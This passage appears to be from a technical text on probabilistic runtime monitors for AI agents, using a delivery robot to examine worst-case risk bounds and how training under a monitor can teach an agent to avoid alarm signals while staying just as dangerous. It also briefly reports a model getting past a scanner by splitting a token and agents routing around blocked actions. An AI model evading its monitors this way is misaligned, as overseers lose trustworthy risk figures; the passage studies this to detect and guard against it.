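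For the robot in Drifting, the worst policy is to take the shortcut at every step. The three-step risk is then 89 per cent from Drifting and 8.2 per cent from Nominal, compared with 44 and 2.7 per cent in the old model. These worst-case figures are still valid upper bounds after the update, which raised the true risks to 70 and 4.9 per cent, and they would remain valid however often the robot later took shortcuts.

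Monitoring the worst-case risk produces more alarms. On a trip with no signals, the worst-case risk reaches 11.1 per cent at the third step, while the old model gives 4.0 per cent. With the 11 per cent threshold from the cost example, the operator would stop every trip. If the robot can also choose when to start drifting, the worst-case risk from Nominal is 88 per cent, and the monitor no longer distinguishes a robot on its usual route from one that is about to enter a zone.

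The bound also holds only for the actions and surroundings in the model, so it does not cover following vans. A less obvious gap appears when the agent uses information that the model lacks. Suppose the shortcut leads into the zone only when a barrier is open, which is 80 per cent of the time. If the robot learns to take the shortcut only when it sees that the barrier is open, the probability that the shortcut leads into the zone becomes 1. The worst-case calculation still uses 0.80, so its result is too low.

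A worst-case method does not necessarily cover changes to the agent's policy. For example, the model in Cleaveland and colleagues' monitor leaves the water's movements open but includes the controller as designed, so a new controller would invalidate the stored risks. The file-dependency monitor of Solko-Breslin and colleagues uses what the agent has done with its files to bound the probability of a leak. A newly trained agent does not invalidate this bound unless it uses tools in ways that nobody specified.

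A reasonable compromise is to assume a limit on the unknown choices. If the robot takes the shortcut at no more than half of its steps in Drifting, the risk from there is at most 70 per cent. The engineer needs evidence for that limit, which is scarce straight after an update. The operator could use the full worst case for the first trips of a new version, then tighten the limit as the log records more choices.

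### Training an agent while its monitor is active

An agent's learning can also depend on the monitor. Suppose the operator deducts reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The robot can avoid the deduction by giving up shortcuts, or by finding shortcuts that don't set off the signal. If a route behind a wall is as fast and as dangerous as the usual shortcut but has nobody nearby, training will favour it. This can happen even if the robot knows nothing about the monitor, because a route with fewer deductions earns more reward.

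If the signal fires on the hidden route with probability 0.10 instead of 0.60, it no longer carries information about drifting. The chance that three steps in Drifting pass without a signal rises from 6 to 73 per cent. The monitor counts the missing signal as evidence for Nominal, so its risk figure falls even though the robot is as dangerous as before.

Training can favour the hidden route even without an explicit penalty. If an alarm ends the trip, the robot earns the delivery reward only on trips without alarms. Using the monitor to remove bad runs from the training data has the same effect. The signal was a good indicator because drifting robots happened to pass close to people, and nothing in training preserves that coincidence.

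Training under a monitor can also work as intended. If every fast route passes close to people, or if the hidden route is slow, the robot does best by staying on the street. The outcome depends on whether avoiding the violation is easier to learn than avoiding its signs, and a model learned before the training can't show which is easier.

The monitors described so far provide only indirect evidence on whether training against a monitor makes its risk figures less accurate. The agents in the tests of *ProbGuard*, SafetyDrift and ShieldAgent were not training against those monitors. OpenAI's model got past the scanner within a single session by splitting the token, and the agents in the customer-transaction experiment turned to other unsafe routes when the system blocked one. In both cases, agents reached an action that a check did not cover. Training could reinforce that kind of behaviour,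 but its effect on the accuracy of a monitor's risk figures was not measured in either case.

An operator can measure this directly if violations are visible afterwards, as they are for the robot. The operator can compare the share of violations with no prior alarm before and after a period of training. If that share rises while the number of alarms falls, the robot has probably learned to avoid the signal. A second sensor that never influences the reward, such as a street camera, gives an independent check, but only until someone uses its readings to decide which version of the robot to keep.
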